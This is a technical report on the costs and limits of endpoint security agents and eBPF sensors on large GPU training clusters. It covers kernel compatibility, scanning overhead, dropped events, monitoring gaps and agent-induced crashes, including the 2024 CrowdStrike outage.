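Duke University's *CrowdStrike "Reduced Functionality Mode" (RFM)* passes on CrowdStrike's advice to disable automatic kernel updates and upgrade only once its agent supports the new kernel. This protects the agent but delays fixes for known kernel security flaws. In *RHEL 9.8 and 10.2 support*, a post to the Lustre mailing list, Cohen (2026) complained that critical kernel vulnerabilities had made updates compulsory and put Lustre "on the critical path for cluster security". Jones replied that getting Lustre into the main Linux kernel would eventually solve the problem, and suggested trying unsupported kernels on a few clients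 in the meantime, perhaps just one.

RHEL 10.1 is a better fit according to the published support lists. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* (2026) for that system list support for the B300 with a 6.12 kernel, Lustre 2.17 lists a slightly earlier build of the same kernel, and both EDR vendors support RHEL 10. But installing or updating NVIDIA's software also moves the node to the latest RHEL 10 release, so a routine update could move it past 10.1, the last release on the Lustre list. Operators also cannot assume that both EDR vendors support close relatives of RHEL 10. Palo Alto Networks lists Rocky Linux 10, but Microsoft's list stops at Rocky 9.

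### What an agent does on an unsupported kernel

Most agents keep running on an unsupported kernel, with some of their functions switched off. How much remains varies a great deal between products.

CrowdStrike's agent for Linux loses the most functionality on an incompatible kernel. It enters reduced functionality mode only if the kernel meets the requirements for neither its kernel mode nor its user mode. In that mode, according to Duke University, the agent processes no events and raises no detections, but it still sends "heartbeat" messages showing that it is installed. An administrator who only counts installed agents would see full coverage on a cluster with no detection. Even a kernel that the Linux vendor fully supports can trigger this mode. Red Hat's *CrowdStrike Agent Operating in a Reduced Functionality Mode* reports a case on a RHEL edition for SAP business software.

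Trend Micro's agent keeps scanning files but loses behaviour monitoring and protection for running containers, which leaves something close to traditional antivirus. The agent reports a reason code, so an operator can set an alert for that code.

Cortex XDR has two levels of fallback. According to Palo Alto Networks' *Cortex XDR Agent for Linux*, administrators can let the agent switch from its kernel module to eBPF, which the company calls user mode and which needs kernel 5.0 or later. The agent still collects events, but it stops checking the kernel's integrity and no longer blocks local privilege escalation, in which an ordinary user gains root. Both losses matter on a shared cluster, where many people can run code and root on one node may give access to the others. The second fallback is asynchronous mode, in which, according to an older Palo Alto Networks description, the agent stops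 sharing endpoint data and stops the continuous monitoring needed for behavioural detection, so most of the EDR function is gone.

Training nodes typically share one system image, so an update to an unsupported kernel can put the agents on all of them into a reduced mode on the same day. On an office network, the same problem might affect only a handful of machines. Operators can catch it before the image reaches the other nodes by upgrading one node first and checking that a harmless test event raises an alert.

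### Module signing under Secure Boot

Secure Boot is a firmware feature that allows only signed boot software to run. Linux distributions commonly extend the check to kernel modules, so an unsigned GPU driver, Lustre client or security module won't load. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, signs some drivers, including the GPU driver for NVIDIA's DGX Spark desktop machine. A security vendor normally signs its module with its own key, which the administrator has to add to the computer's list of machine owner keys.

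Trend Micro's driver fails to load if the vendor's key is missing from that list or has expired, so an agent can lose functions even when the kernel hasn't changed. Operators who compile a Lustre client in-house also need to sign it, with a key that they create and have to protect.

Adding a machine owner key usually requires someone to confirm it on the console during boot. On a thousand nodes, operators would want to script this through the management controllers or install the keys before deployment. Each extra trusted key also adds risk, because an intruder who steals it can sign a malicious module. Turning Secure Boot off avoids this work but removes the signature check for every module.

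### Arm hosts and vendor-specific systems

NVIDIA's GB200 and GB300 systems combine Blackwell GPUs with Grace, an Arm-based CPU that can't directly run software compiled for Intel and AMD processors. The large EDR vendors now mostly support Arm. Defender's support for Arm servers became generally available in April 2025, and Cortex XDR supports Ubuntu 24.04 on Arm in every agent version on its current list. Some features are still missing, such as a user mode for Cortex XDR on RHEL 8 on Arm.

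The kernel is a bigger obstacle than the processor. Canonical (2025) recommends an NVIDIA kernel for these machines that uses 64 KB memory pages instead of the usual 4 KB. A module built for the ordinary Arm kernel won't load into it. Neither EDR vendor's list of supported distributions includes page size, so a listing for "Ubuntu 24.04, Arm" doesn't show whether this kernel is supported. For Cortex XDR's module, an administrator has to find the exact kernel in Palo Alto Networks' *Linux Kernel Versions*, a separate reference organised by distribution and processor type.

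These kernels also change quickly. The GB200 started with kernel 6.8 in April 2025 and had moved through 6.11, 6.14 and 6.17 to 7.0 by September 2026, all on Ubuntu 24.04. Microsoft treats Defender as independent of the kernel version on supported distributions, so these changes should not affect it. A vendor that ships kernel modules has to support each new version. Trend Micro typically releases a support package within two weeks of a new kernel, but only for general-purpose kernels and certain extended-support versions. It excludes customised and appliance kernels, which may well include NVIDIA's variant.

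Switching to an ordinary Ubuntu kernel so that the agent can run might slow down or break jobs that rely on GPUDirect Storage, which moves data between storage and GPU memory without passing it through the CPU's memory. Ubuntu's changelog for the NVIDIA variant of kernel 7.0 includes changes to the storage driver for this feature.

HPE's Cray OS, which runs Frontier and other large supercomputers, derives from SUSE Linux Enterprise Server. Neither EDR vendor lists Cray OS, although both list SUSE's own system. Microsoft lets customers run Defender on customised systems derived from a supported distribution, but expects them to test it themselves and, if necessary, reproduce any fault on the standard version. A fault involving the supercomputer's own network driver may be impossible to reproduce there, and Microsoft might then not investigate further.

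### On-access scanning of datasets, checkpoints and containers

An on-access scanner checks a file when a program opens it, and if the scanner uses permission events, the program waits for the result. This works reasonably well on a laptop, where people open a few files at a time, but training jobs can open thousands of files a second.

Suppose the data-loading processes on one node together open 2,000 small files a second and each check takes 1 ms. The checks add two seconds of waiting for every second of training, divided among the loaders. With 32 loaders, each spends about 6% of its time waiting, which may not slow the GPUs. With four loaders, each spends 50% of its time waiting, and the GPUs could easily run short of data. Packing the examples into fewer, larger files reduces the number of checks, but each check may then have to read much more data.

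Each node runs its own agent, and the agents don't normally share results, so every node may scan the same shared files. If 60 agents each scan the same 100 GB of training data, the storage system has to deliver 6 TB. A scanner can reduce this by keeping a record of files it has checked or by skipping very large ones, though skipping leaves the large files unchecked.

Checkpoints cause a burst of writes instead. A scanner that checks each new file after the job closes it may have to read back hundreds of gigabytes just as the job resumes loading data. The scanner is unlikely to find anything in the weights themselves, but the checkpoint's format can matter because loading a Python pickle file can run code.

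The scanner may not cover the shared storage. Defender's real-time protection doesn't support Lustre, so an administrator has to set up custom scans to check it. Real-time protection does support NFS, a common network file system, but for version 3 Microsoft tells administrators to set an export option called no_root_squash, because scans may fail without it. By default, an NFS server treats root on a client machine as an unprivileged user, and this option turns that protection off. An intruder with root on one compute node could then read or change other people's files on that storage, so setting the option for the scanner increases the damage an intrusion can do.

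Fanotify itself misses some file activity on shared storage. It doesn't report changes that another machine makes to a network file system, so the agent on a compute node won't detect a user altering a dataset from the login node. It also doesn't report reads and writes through memory mapping, which many data loaders use to treat a file as if it were in memory, although the scanner can still check the file when the loader opens it.

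Containers have many small files and strict timing requirements. When a job starts on 1,000 nodes, all of them may unpack or mount the same image at once, and each node's scanner may check the same Python libraries. Swimlane's *Endpoint Security Exclusions for Kubernetes Nodes* warns that scanning active container layers and storage mounts can delay startup, prevent storage from mounting and make nodes unstable. (Kubernetes runs containers across a cluster.) Swimlane recommends excluding these directories and the main container processes from on-access scanning, though its guidance concerns ordinary servers with products such as Trellix.

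### What exclusions leave unwatched

An exclusion makes the scanner ignore a directory, a file or everything that a named process opens. On a training node, the obvious candidates are the dataset, the checkpoint directory and the container layers. These hold most of the files that a job uses, including its program code. If the container layers are excluded, the scanner will not check a malicious package that someone has added to a container image.

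Excluding a process from scanning can leave an even wider gap. If the exclusion covers the container runtime, the scanner may ignore any files the runtime unpacks, wherever it puts them. In some products the exclusion also covers the process's children, which could include the training job. An intruder who can read the agent's configuration, or guess it from a vendor's public recommendations, knows where to leave files so that the agent won't scan them.

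What the agent records from an excluded directory depends on the product. Some exclusions apply only to file scanning, so the agent can still report a suspicious program that starts there. Others suppress those events too. Administrators can check by running a harmless test program from each excluded directory and looking for it in the telemetry.

Swimlane limits its exclusions to on-access scanning and still allows scheduled scans during maintenance. Scanning each container image once in the registry, before any job can use it, avoids a thousand repeated checks. Operators can do the same for datasets when they first copy them onto the cluster. Both approaches depend on the files staying unchanged afterward, so they need read-only storage or a comparison of cryptographic hashes. Neither covers files a job creates while it runs, such as downloaded scripts or newly compiled programs.

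## What do eBPF sensors see, and what do they cost?

A node still needs a live sensor to detect what a job does while it runs, and most newer Linux sensors use eBPF. Their overhead depends mainly on how often the monitored events occur, and a training node can generate few of them for hours and then a great many within a few seconds.

### From loading to alert

Suppose an operator wants a record of every connection a compute node opens to an address outside the cluster. A developer writes a short program, usually in C, and compiles it into bytecode, the instructions for a simple virtual machine. The agent passes the bytecode to the kernel through the bpf system call, which normally requires root.

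Part of the kernel called the verifier then checks the program and rejects it if it might loop forever, run for too many instructions or access memory outside its bounds. These checks make a crash much less likely than with a kernel module, but they also keep the programs simple. *eBPF-Based Cybersecurity Mechanisms* (Kostopoulos, Tsakonas and Markakis, 2026) reviewed 54 studies and found that these limits restrict complex detection inside the kernel. Once the verifier accepts a program, the kernel translates it into native processor instructions.

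Next, the agent attaches the program to a hook, the point in the kernel where it will run. *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (Houssel, Levillain and colleagues, 2026) compares four types of program on a 24-core machine. The test workloads did little except accept network connections, write files or start processes. The table gives the extra CPU time with a single hook per event.

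| Program type | Where it attaches | Stable between kernel versions? | Network | Files | Processes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracepoint | Fixed points that kernel developers maintain | Yes | 1.43% | 8.63% | 1.22% |
| Kprobe | Almost any kernel function, through a processor interrupt | No | 1.66% | 9.10% | 1.30% |
| Tracing | Most of the same functions, through a direct jump | No | 0.76% | 8.12% | 1.15% |
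| LSM | Security checks that modules such as SELinux use | Yes | 0.89% | 7.27% | 1.13% |

The first three rows are for hooks at the start of a system call, before the kernel has decided whether to allow it. Recording the outcome takes a second hook at the end, which roughly doubles the sensor's work. An LSM program needs only one hook, because the kernel can run it after all other security checks have passed. But it then misses refused attempts, which can be an early sign of an intruder.

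In the connection example, the program runs each time a process opens a connection, and reads the process ID, the user and the destination. If the destination is inside the cluster, the program exits. Otherwise it writes a record to a ring buffer, a fixed-size area of memory that the kernel shares with the agent. The agent reads the record in user space, adds details such as the container and the parent process, and raises an alert if the record matches one of its rules.

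Operators can attach eBPF programs without rebooting, according to *A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK* (2026). They could therefore add a probe partway through a weeks-long training run.

### One program for many kernels

An eBPF program often has to read the kernel's data structures, and their layout changes between versions. The field that identifies a process's parent might start at byte 1,200 in one kernel and byte 1,264 in the next. A program hard-coded to use offset 1,200 would read the wrong data on the second kernel.

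Type information solves most of this problem. Many Linux kernels now include a compact description of the name, type and position of every field in their structures. The compiled eBPF program lists the fields it needs by name. Before loading the program, the agent looks up those fields' positions in the running kernel and corrects the program to match. Developers call this "compile once, run everywhere", or CO-RE.

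Falco is a widely used open-source sensor. Its developers explain that its original eBPF probe needed a separate build for each kernel version, while the newer one uses CO-RE. They removed the old probe in version 0.44, in May 2026.

CO-RE can't help if the kernel lacks type information, as it might in a stripped-down custom image, or if kernel developers remove a function that the sensor hooks. The verifier also changes between kernel versions and may reject a program that it used to accept. The release notes for Falco 0.44 list verifier fixes for kernel 6.19 and newer, and support for kernel 7.0, which DGX OS 8 uses. Operators moving to DGX OS 8 should therefore update Falco first. Like Cortex XDR, Falco depends on the kernel version, although one Falco build can cover many kernels.

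### Falco, Tetragon and Tracee

Falco does most of its filtering in user space. An administrator chooses which system calls to monitor, and the kernel sends events for those calls to a process that checks them against the rules. Falco reports suspicious activity but can't block it. A separate program, Falco Talon, can respond to its alerts, but by then the suspicious call has usually finished.

Tetragon filters events inside the kernel and can block them there. A policy can select events by program, container or function argument, so harmless events needn't reach user space. Tetragon's *Enforcement* describes two ways to block. One is to return an error instead of running the function, which generally works only for system calls and security checks. The other is to send the process a signal that kills it. Returning an error is less disruptive on a training node, because a training worker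 that can't open an SSH key may carry on, whereas killing the worker stops the whole job.

Tracee falls between the two. It can filter inside the kernel by process, user or container, according to Houssel and colleagues, and it comes with ready-made programs for particular security events. *eBPF-PATROL* (2025), which presents a rival tool, lists both Falco and Tracee as unable to block an operation in real time.

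In *Comparative Analysis of eBPF-Based Runtime Security Monitoring Tools* (2025), Syairozi and Arizal ran Falco, Tracee and Tetragon on separate clusters, each with three nodes of two virtual CPUs. They simulated a container escape, a denial-of-service attack and cryptocurrency mining, 20 times each. All three tools detected every attack, with average detection times of 0.4 to 1.6 seconds. When no attack was running, Falco used 43% of one core, Tracee 9% and Tetragon 0.65%. Falco used the least memory, at 397 MB, compared with 573 MB for Tracee and 635 MB for Tetragon.

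The CPU figures probably understate Tetragon's overhead. Syairozi and Arizal measured only the CPU time of each tool's own containers. Tetragon does much of its work in the kernel, where the time an eBPF program spends filtering an event counts toward the application that made the call. The three tools also have different default policies, so they may not have been monitoring the same events.

### Event rate and cost per event

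The CPU time that a sensor uses each second is roughly

*r* × *c* + *u*

where *r* is the number of times its kernel programs run each second, *c* is the time per run and *u* is the time the agent spends in user space. The first part delays the monitored application directly. The second usually runs on another core and delays the application only if they compete for resources.

In a log from a 96-CPU server in Falco's documentation, Falco's kernel programs took an average of 194 nanoseconds at the start of a system call and 205 at the end, or about 0.4 microseconds per call. They ran for 934 billion calls but produced 48.5 billion events, so most runs ended without a record. If the event rate was steady, the log covers about six days, and the kernel programs used about 0.72 of a core, or 0.75% of the server's CPU capacity. This estimate excludes Falco's user-space work.

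A steady training loop makes relatively few system calls that are relevant to a security sensor. The CPU process launches most GPU work by writing to memory the driver has already mapped for it, and RDMA transfers bypass the kernel. Some communication threads, however, repeatedly make a system call while they wait for data. Each call can trigger a sensor's program even if the sensor discards the event, but the delay falls mostly in time the thread would have spent waiting.

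Data loading adds more events. In the earlier example of on-access scanning, the loaders on a node open 2,000 small files a second. If they make four system calls for each file, the kernel programs use 3.2 milliseconds of CPU time per second. The scanner caused about 600 times as much delay. Writing a checkpoint needs few calls for its size. A 204 GB checkpoint written in 1 MB pieces takes about 204,000 writes across all the nodes, and a sensor may not need to record writes.

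The sensor is busiest when a job starts. If 72 Python processes on a node each open 5,000 files within three seconds while importing libraries, the sensor has to handle 120,000 file events a second. The kernel programs would still use only about 5% of one core, but the user-space agent does much more work per event and may fall behind.

This pattern suggests that the hooks are unlikely to slow a large training job much. Each one interrupts a process for less than a microsecond, and queued work can easily keep the GPU busy for that long. The long, irregular pauses that synchronization amplifies more likely come from bursts of work in the agent's own process.

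### Wilson's experiment on a supercomputer

The most relevant published test took place on a university cluster without GPUs. In *Securing the Soft Underbelly of a Supercomputer with BPF Probes*, Wilson (2020) measured how much eBPF probes slowed a parallel program and whether they detected simulated attacks. CSIAC, an information centre sponsored by the US defence department, republished the paper in 2021.

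Billy Wilson ran Linpack, a standard benchmark that solves a large system of linear equations and keeps every core busy, on eight identical nodes. Each node had two 14-core Intel processors and a 56-gigabit InfiniBand connection. Wilson ran the benchmark on each node alone, on four pairs, on two groups of four and twice on all eight nodes. Repeating these 16 runs with probes brought the total to 32.

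During the runs with probes, a script on each node ran a harmless simulated attack every 1 to 15 seconds. Each time, it looked up a domain (often a cryptocurrency mining site), switched to root with sudo, opened an SSH tunnel, or tried to connect to a random private address. Wilson wrote one probe for each kind of attack.

| Probe | Where it attached | Simulated attacks | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
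| Domain lookups | Functions in the standard C library | 1,703 | 19,627 |
| Changes of user | A function in the login library | 1,720 | 5,160 |
| SSH tunnels | A tracepoint for changes in a connection's state | 1,713 | 3,425 |
| TCP connections leaving the cluster | The kernel function that opens connections | 1,766 | 4,902 |

The largest loss Wilson reported on a single node was 0.41% of the node's theoretical peak speed, which is 0.48% of its speed without probes. Seven of the eight nodes were slower with probes, and the average loss was about 0.2%. The attack script ran only when the probes were active, so some of that loss may have come from the attacks.

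All six two-node and four-node tests ran faster with probes, by 0.09% to 0.65% of peak. Probes can't speed up a program, so something else, perhaps temperature or network traffic, affected the results by at least that much.

The eight-node results varied even more. Wilson's first pair of runs showed a loss of 1.62% and the second a gain of 1.46%. The averages with and without probes differed by only 0.08%, but two runs under the same conditions differed by about 2%. Wilson called these results inconclusive. With only two runs in each condition, the test couldn't have detected a loss of half a percent.

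The probes logged all the attacks, but they produced nearly five records per attack. Some were duplicates, such as the three records for each use of sudo. Others came from Linpack, whose processes looked up the names of the participating nodes and opened connections within their own machine. A larger job could produce far more of these records. If a launcher on each of 1,000 nodes looked up every node's name, starting the job would produce a million records.

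The probes also sometimes logged an attack without recording the useful details. When the script used dig or host, the lookup probe recorded a lookup of the node's own address instead of the suspicious domain. An attacker could avoid this probe by using a program that doesn't use the standard C library for lookups. The detection result is weaker than it sounds because of these gaps and because Wilson designed the attacks and the probes to match.

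In one respect, Linpack is a harder test than GPU training, because it leaves no idle CPU cores for the probes. But the runs lasted only 15 to 47 minutes and included no GPU driver, data loading or checkpoints. The probes recorded relatively rare events, whereas a commercial agent typically records every process start and many file operations, and sends the records to a remote service. A test on eight nodes also can't show how much synchronization would amplify any delays on 1,000 nodes.

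### Overhead in newer tests

In tests from 2025 and 2026, security sensors mostly added little overhead on a single machine. GoLeash (2025), which limits what Go programs can do to stop supply-chain attacks, added about 2.1% to the CPU time per request on several servers. eBPF-PATROL slowed its test programs by less than 2.5% on average. Kostopoulos and colleagues found a median CPU overhead of 2.4% across the studies they reviewed, and 10% to 20% for sensors on the busiest kernel paths. They note that few of these systems had been validated in real-world use.

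A security check is much faster if the kernel can complete it alone. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) tested a monitor that can block a file operation because of what the process did earlier. Opening and closing a file normally took 1,318 nanoseconds. The monitor added 61 nanoseconds if no policy applied to the process, 240 with a simple policy and 432 with the most complex one. eBPF-PATROL, which communicates with a user-space process through ring buffers, took an average of 23 microseconds to reach a decision, at least 50 times the delay added by the in-kernel monitor.

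A sensor's overhead also depends on where it filters events. Houssel and colleagues ran two identical containers and monitored only one. For the process workload, overhead was 0.45% when the kernel ran the eBPF program only for the chosen container, 0.85% when the program ran for both and discarded the unwanted events, and 1.66% when user space discarded them. The method with the lowest overhead works only with LSM programs and needs kernel 6.0 or later. It relies on cgroups, the Linux groups that hold a container's processes. Slurm can put each job in its own cgroup, so operators could apply different monitoring to different jobs. Leaving a trusted training job unmonitored would reduce overhead the most, but the sensor would then miss a poisoned package inside that job.

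Falco reduced its overhead in version 0.42, released in autumn 2025, by producing an event only at the end of each monitored system call, instead of one at the start and another at the end. This nearly halved the number of events, cut Falco's CPU use by up to 30% and made monitored programs up to 20% faster. The last figure implies that older versions slowed some programs by at least a fifth. Those programs presumably made system calls almost constantly, which a training loop does not.

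None of these tests measured a synchronized job on several nodes, and an extra 2% of CPU time per request doesn't mean training would be 2% slower.

Performance tracing tools use the same hooks. *Host-Side Telemetry for Performance Diagnosis in Cloud and HPC GPU Infrastructure* (Darzi, Pareja and Bharadwaj, 2025) describes a tool built to find out why GPU work sometimes slows down. It combines kernel events from the network, the scheduler and the disks with measurements from the GPUs. On one node with four A100 GPUs, it used 1.21% of the CPU when sampling 100 times a second. This is the closest published figure for a GPU node, but the tool doesn't look for intruders, and the figure doesn't show whether communication between the GPUs became slower. The tool may be more useful for investigating whether a security agent is interrupting a job, since it correctly identified competition for the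 CPU in about 83% of trials.

Performance tools can also save work by adding up events in the kernel, which security sensors often can't do. *uringscope* (2026) traces fast storage, where a million operations a second produce at least two million events. It normally keeps running totals in the kernel and sends only those to user space. A security sensor usually has to report which process opened which file, and a total doesn't contain that information.

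### Dropped events

When events arrive faster than the agent can read them, the ring buffer fills up and the sensor loses new records, while the monitored program keeps running. This trade-off suits a training job, but the lost records leave gaps in the evidence. *WOOTdroid* (2026), a paper on tracing Android phones, notes that one missing connection record can break the link between a suspicious download and the server it contacted.

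With Falco, this problem is especially likely on large machines because a single thread processes its main event stream. Its developers say that fewer than 1,000 events per second per CPU is usually fine and that more than 3,000 may be difficult. On a node with 256 logical CPUs, 1,000 per CPU would be 256,000 a second. In Falco's *Introduce conditional kernel-side event filtering*, a discussion that predates version 0.42, a maintainer estimated that Falco could handle about 100,000 a second in total with acceptable losses. Version 0.44 includes preparatory work for multithreaded processing but doesn't yet support it.

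That discussion began when a user reported that Falco lost many events on servers with up to 128 CPUs, even though it had a whole core to itself. The worst case was more than 21 million events a second. The maintainer replied that Falco couldn't handle this yet and suggested monitoring only process starts at first, then adding other system calls. The maintainer also said that file opens are typically the biggest problem.

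The user instead wrote a patch that discarded file events inside the kernel if the path began with a chosen prefix. On one busy system, this cut memory use by about 60% and the drop rate by about 30%. The maintainers were interested but cautious. More work in the kernel can slow every application, and the verifier may reject a more complex program on some kernels. Path matching can also fail, because a program may give only a relative path or go through a symbolic link. The user pointed out that ignoring any directory an attacker can write to would be unsafe. On a training cluster, that could rule out filtering the dataset and checkpoint directories, which produce much of the noise.

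A sensor can lose events even when their average rate is low. *Diagnosing applications' I/O behavior through system call observability* (2023) describes a database test that made 549 million system calls over at least 3 hours and 48 minutes, an average of at most about 40,000 a second. The tracer had a 256 MB buffer for each core but still lost 3.5% of the calls, probably during bursts. Houssel and colleagues found much heavier losses in research tools that link events into graphs of cause and effect. Four of the five tools they tested lost 90% to 100% of events in most workloads. The fifth, eAudit, lost none while monitoring 81 system calls, but it postpones building the graph and added 12% to CPU time in the file test.

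Falco's developers suggest accepting the loss of 1% to 2% of events on the busiest servers. Whether that is reasonable depends on which events are lost. Missing some of a dataset's file opens matters little, but an intruder could flood the buffer with harmless calls to hide a more important one. Falco's *Actions For Dropped System Call Events* explains that Falco checks every second for failed writes to the buffer, and administrators can have it raise an alert when it finds them. On a training cluster, a node deserves a closer look if it starts losing events while the others in the same job do not.

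### Activity that the hooks miss

A sensor can also record the wrong information. When a program opens a file, it gives the kernel the memory address of the filename. If the sensor reads the name at the start of the call, another thread can change it before the kernel reads it, so the sensor records a harmless file while the kernel opens a different one. Houssel and colleagues found that 282 of the 407 system calls in Linux 6.14 take at least one memory address, as do 30 of the 41 calls in Falco's attack rules and 14 of the 19 in Tracee's. LSM programs resist this attack because they run after the kernel has made its own copy. Falco still captures some data at the start of certain calls as a partial defence.

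The LSM hooks also have gaps. Studies of Linux 4.3 found that some ways of moving data between processes, including certain uses of pipes and shared memory, didn't pass through them. Kernel developers have since added some of the missing hooks, but nobody has shown that the set is complete. None of the developers whose tools Houssel and colleagues examined had checked whether the hooks they chose were sufficient.

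Programs can use io_uring, a Linux interface for fast input and output, to place many requests in shared memory and submit them with one system call instead of a separate call for each. A sensor that monitors only the usual system calls for opening files and making connections can miss these requests. It needs LSM hooks or tracepoints inside io_uring to detect them.

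## Can a security agent crash or expose the whole cluster?

Yes, because one vendor supplies and updates the same highly privileged program on every node. The nodes of a training cluster have the same hardware, operating system image and usually agent version, so an update that crashes one of them will probably crash the rest. Operators keep spare nodes for hardware failures, which mostly hit one machine at a time, but the spares have the same agent and could crash too.

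A faulty agent update is less likely to crash every machine in an office at once, because many laptops are off at any given moment and the others run a mix of versions. Compute nodes run day and night and can all fetch the update within minutes. If the login nodes, scheduler and storage servers run the same agent, operators may also lose the machines they need for the repair.

### What one crash costs

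Suppose that a job on 1,024 nodes with eight GPUs each loses one node 15 minutes after its last checkpoint, and needs 10 minutes to restart on a spare. All 8,192 GPUs lose 25 minutes, so the crash costs

1,024 × 8 × 25/60 ≈ 3,400 GPU-hours

The GPUs in the crashed node account for only 3.3 of those hours. Less frequent checkpoints make the loss much larger. In Lablup's job, checkpoints were 2.25 hours apart and reloading one took 31 minutes. With those times, the average crash would waste about 13,400 GPU-hours.

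Even a very reliable agent could therefore waste training time. If it crashes each machine at random, once in ten years on average, a company with 1,024 laptops has a crash every three and a half days, and each time one person restarts a laptop. A training job on 1,024 machines has just as many crashes, but each one stops all the GPUs. The job loses about 0.5% of its time with the 25-minute recovery and 1.9% with Lablup's intervals.

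If an update crashes every node at once, the job still loses only 15 minutes of work, but it has no spare nodes to restart on. Each hour of repairs then wastes another 8,192 GPU-hours.

### The outage of 19 July 2024

The best-documented failure of this kind happened on Windows, when CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its Falcon sensor. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines.

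The update was a configuration file with patterns for the sensor to match, and it contained no new program code. CrowdStrike sends these files between releases of the sensor itself, which it updates fairly slowly. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to February 2024, when version 7.11 of the sensor introduced a way to detect attacks that misuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data.

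The definition of this detection listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. The mismatch did no harm at first because the test patterns and the first few patterns that customers received accepted any value in the 21st field, so the sensor never had to read it. On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent two more patterns, one of which required a specific value in that field. The company's validation program had approved them because it assumed that the sensor would supply 21 inputs.

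The next time Windows notified the sensor of relevant activity, the sensor's driver looked for the 21st entry in a list of 20. It treated whatever lay past the end of the list as a memory address and tried to read from that address, which was invalid. In an ordinary program, this error would normally have ended only that program, but the driver ran in the kernel, so Windows halted the whole machine.

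According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Many of the machines that already had it could still crash at each restart, because the file was on the disk and the driver loads early in the boot process. It took until 29 July for about 99% of the Windows sensors to come back online.

Some customers had set their systems to stay one or two sensor releases behind, but this didn't protect them because the setting didn't cover configuration files.

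CrowdStrike then added a check on the number of fields when it builds the sensor, and another to stop the sensor from reading past the end of the list. Its tests now try specific values in every field. CrowdStrike releases new patterns to a small group of machines first and then to progressively larger groups, pausing at each stage to look for problems. Customers can also choose where and when to install them.

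These are fairly ordinary precautions. Laura Nolan, writing for USENIX, would not be surprised if several of them were in the company's issue tracker before the outage. This guess fits the sociologist Charles Perrow's argument, which Nolan cites, that most serious accidents come from mismanagement, too few resources and pressure to produce.

### Crashes on Linux

The July update went only to Windows machines, but CrowdStrike's sensor had already been linked to Linux crashes that spring. In April 2024, Debian users reported kernel panics, the Linux equivalent of the Windows crash, with kernel 6.1.0-20. Damian (2024) recalled in *Bug#1069642* that the fault appeared in one of two kernel functions that perform security checks. The original reporter then noticed that all the employer's machines ran the sensor, which would explain why a computer at home didn't crash.

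Blank (2024), replying for Debian, closed the report, told the users not to return with machines in that state, and asked them to get the sensor's kernel module from CrowdStrike. Nearly four weeks later, Blank was still asking for a response. These messages give strong reason to suspect the sensor but don't identify the bug.

Neowin describes a worse case from the same month, in which all the Debian servers at a civic technology lab crashed at once after a CrowdStrike update and would not boot until staff removed the sensor. CrowdStrike reportedly took weeks to explain that its tests had not included this Debian configuration. The story is based on one team member's account in an online forum.

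Later crashes have better technical evidence. Simpson (2025), in *Kernel Panics Caused by CrowdStrike Falcon Sensor on Rocky Linux*, describes servers that panicked while starting containers and attributes the panics to memory corruption from CrowdStrike's kernel module. Starting a container launches many programs in quick succession, and the sensor's module runs at each launch. A large training job starts containers on every node at once, so even a rare fault would have many chances to stop the job.

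Red Hat also documents a crash inside Carbon Black's module, and Broadcom's *Kernel Panic After Upgrade of the Linux Kernel to RHEL 9.7* warns that an update to Symantec's module can crash the machine. None of these notices gives the number of affected machines, so we can't tell from them how often agents crash Linux.

Operators may also struggle to get help. Red Hat's *System crashed at cshook_network_ops_inet6_sockraw_release+0x171a9* refers customers to CrowdStrike because Red Hat does not troubleshoot third-party software. It suggests disabling the sensor in the meantime, if the customer's security team allows it.

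### Does eBPF make kernel crashes impossible?

*No More Blue Fridays* (Gregg et al., 2024), published three days after the Windows outage, argues that security vendors should move their kernel code to eBPF. It claims that eBPF programs "cannot crash the entire system" because the kernel's verifier rejects unsafe ones. But it also mentions that CrowdStrike had discovered a Linux kernel panic in eBPF's own management code.

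In a support notice, Red Hat documents a kernel crash on RHEL 9.4. The log shows that CrowdStrike's sensor was loading an eBPF program. While checking the program, the kernel's verifier tried to write to an invalid address, and the kernel crashed. The log marks the kernel as "not tainted", meaning that no proprietary or unsigned module had been loaded, so CrowdStrike's own module can't have been the cause.

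Gregg's claim is therefore right only in a narrow sense. The eBPF program never ran, so it didn't crash the kernel, but the attempt to load it did. The crash in Red Hat's example came almost eight minutes after boot. By then, a compute node could have passed its health checks and joined a job.

In *Crowdstrike*, a thread on the Rocky Linux forum, users avoided the same problem by switching the sensor from eBPF to its kernel module. One reported that the server then worked but the sensor was in reduced functionality mode, and so detected nothing. A new kernel fixed the problem permanently.

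Programs that pass the verifier aren't always safe. Enginsight lists a kernel flaw, since fixed, that let one type of verified program trigger a serious kernel fault by supplying a bad memory address. *eBPF Security in the Wild* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which small errors in the verifier's logic led it to accept unsafe programs.

Still, eBPF probably prevents many crashes, since the verifier checks for out-of-bounds reads like the one in July 2024. A single kernel fix also protects users of every eBPF product. When an eBPF sensor fails, the node usually loses monitoring. Broadcom's *Carbon Black Cloud Linux Sensor reporting 'Error (Contact support)' on RHEL 9.8* describes a sensor that reported an error or went into bypass mode because a newer kernel would not load its program. Fournier's *Hardening eBPF for runtime security* reports that some hooks failed silently during five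 years of running Datadog's eBPF security product. The training job continues, but an intruder may go unnoticed.

### The agent as a target

An agent that can read any file and stop any process is also useful to an attacker. Many products let an analyst kill processes, isolate machines, and run commands remotely. Someone who takes over an administrator's account on the vendor's console might be able to do all of this on every node, and their commands could look like a legitimate investigation. They could stop a training job by isolating a single node.

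The connection to the vendor is another risk. A cloud-managed agent needs a route from the compute nodes to the vendor's servers, typically through a proxy. In February 2025, CrowdStrike disclosed a flaw in its Linux sensor, CVE-2025-1146, and released fixed versions. The sensor could fail to check properly that it was connected to CrowdStrike's servers, so an attacker who controlled the network traffic might have been able to impersonate them. Encryption and signed updates don't help if attackers compromise the vendor itself. In 2020, attackers who had compromised SolarWinds delivered their code to its customers in a signed update to its network monitoring software.

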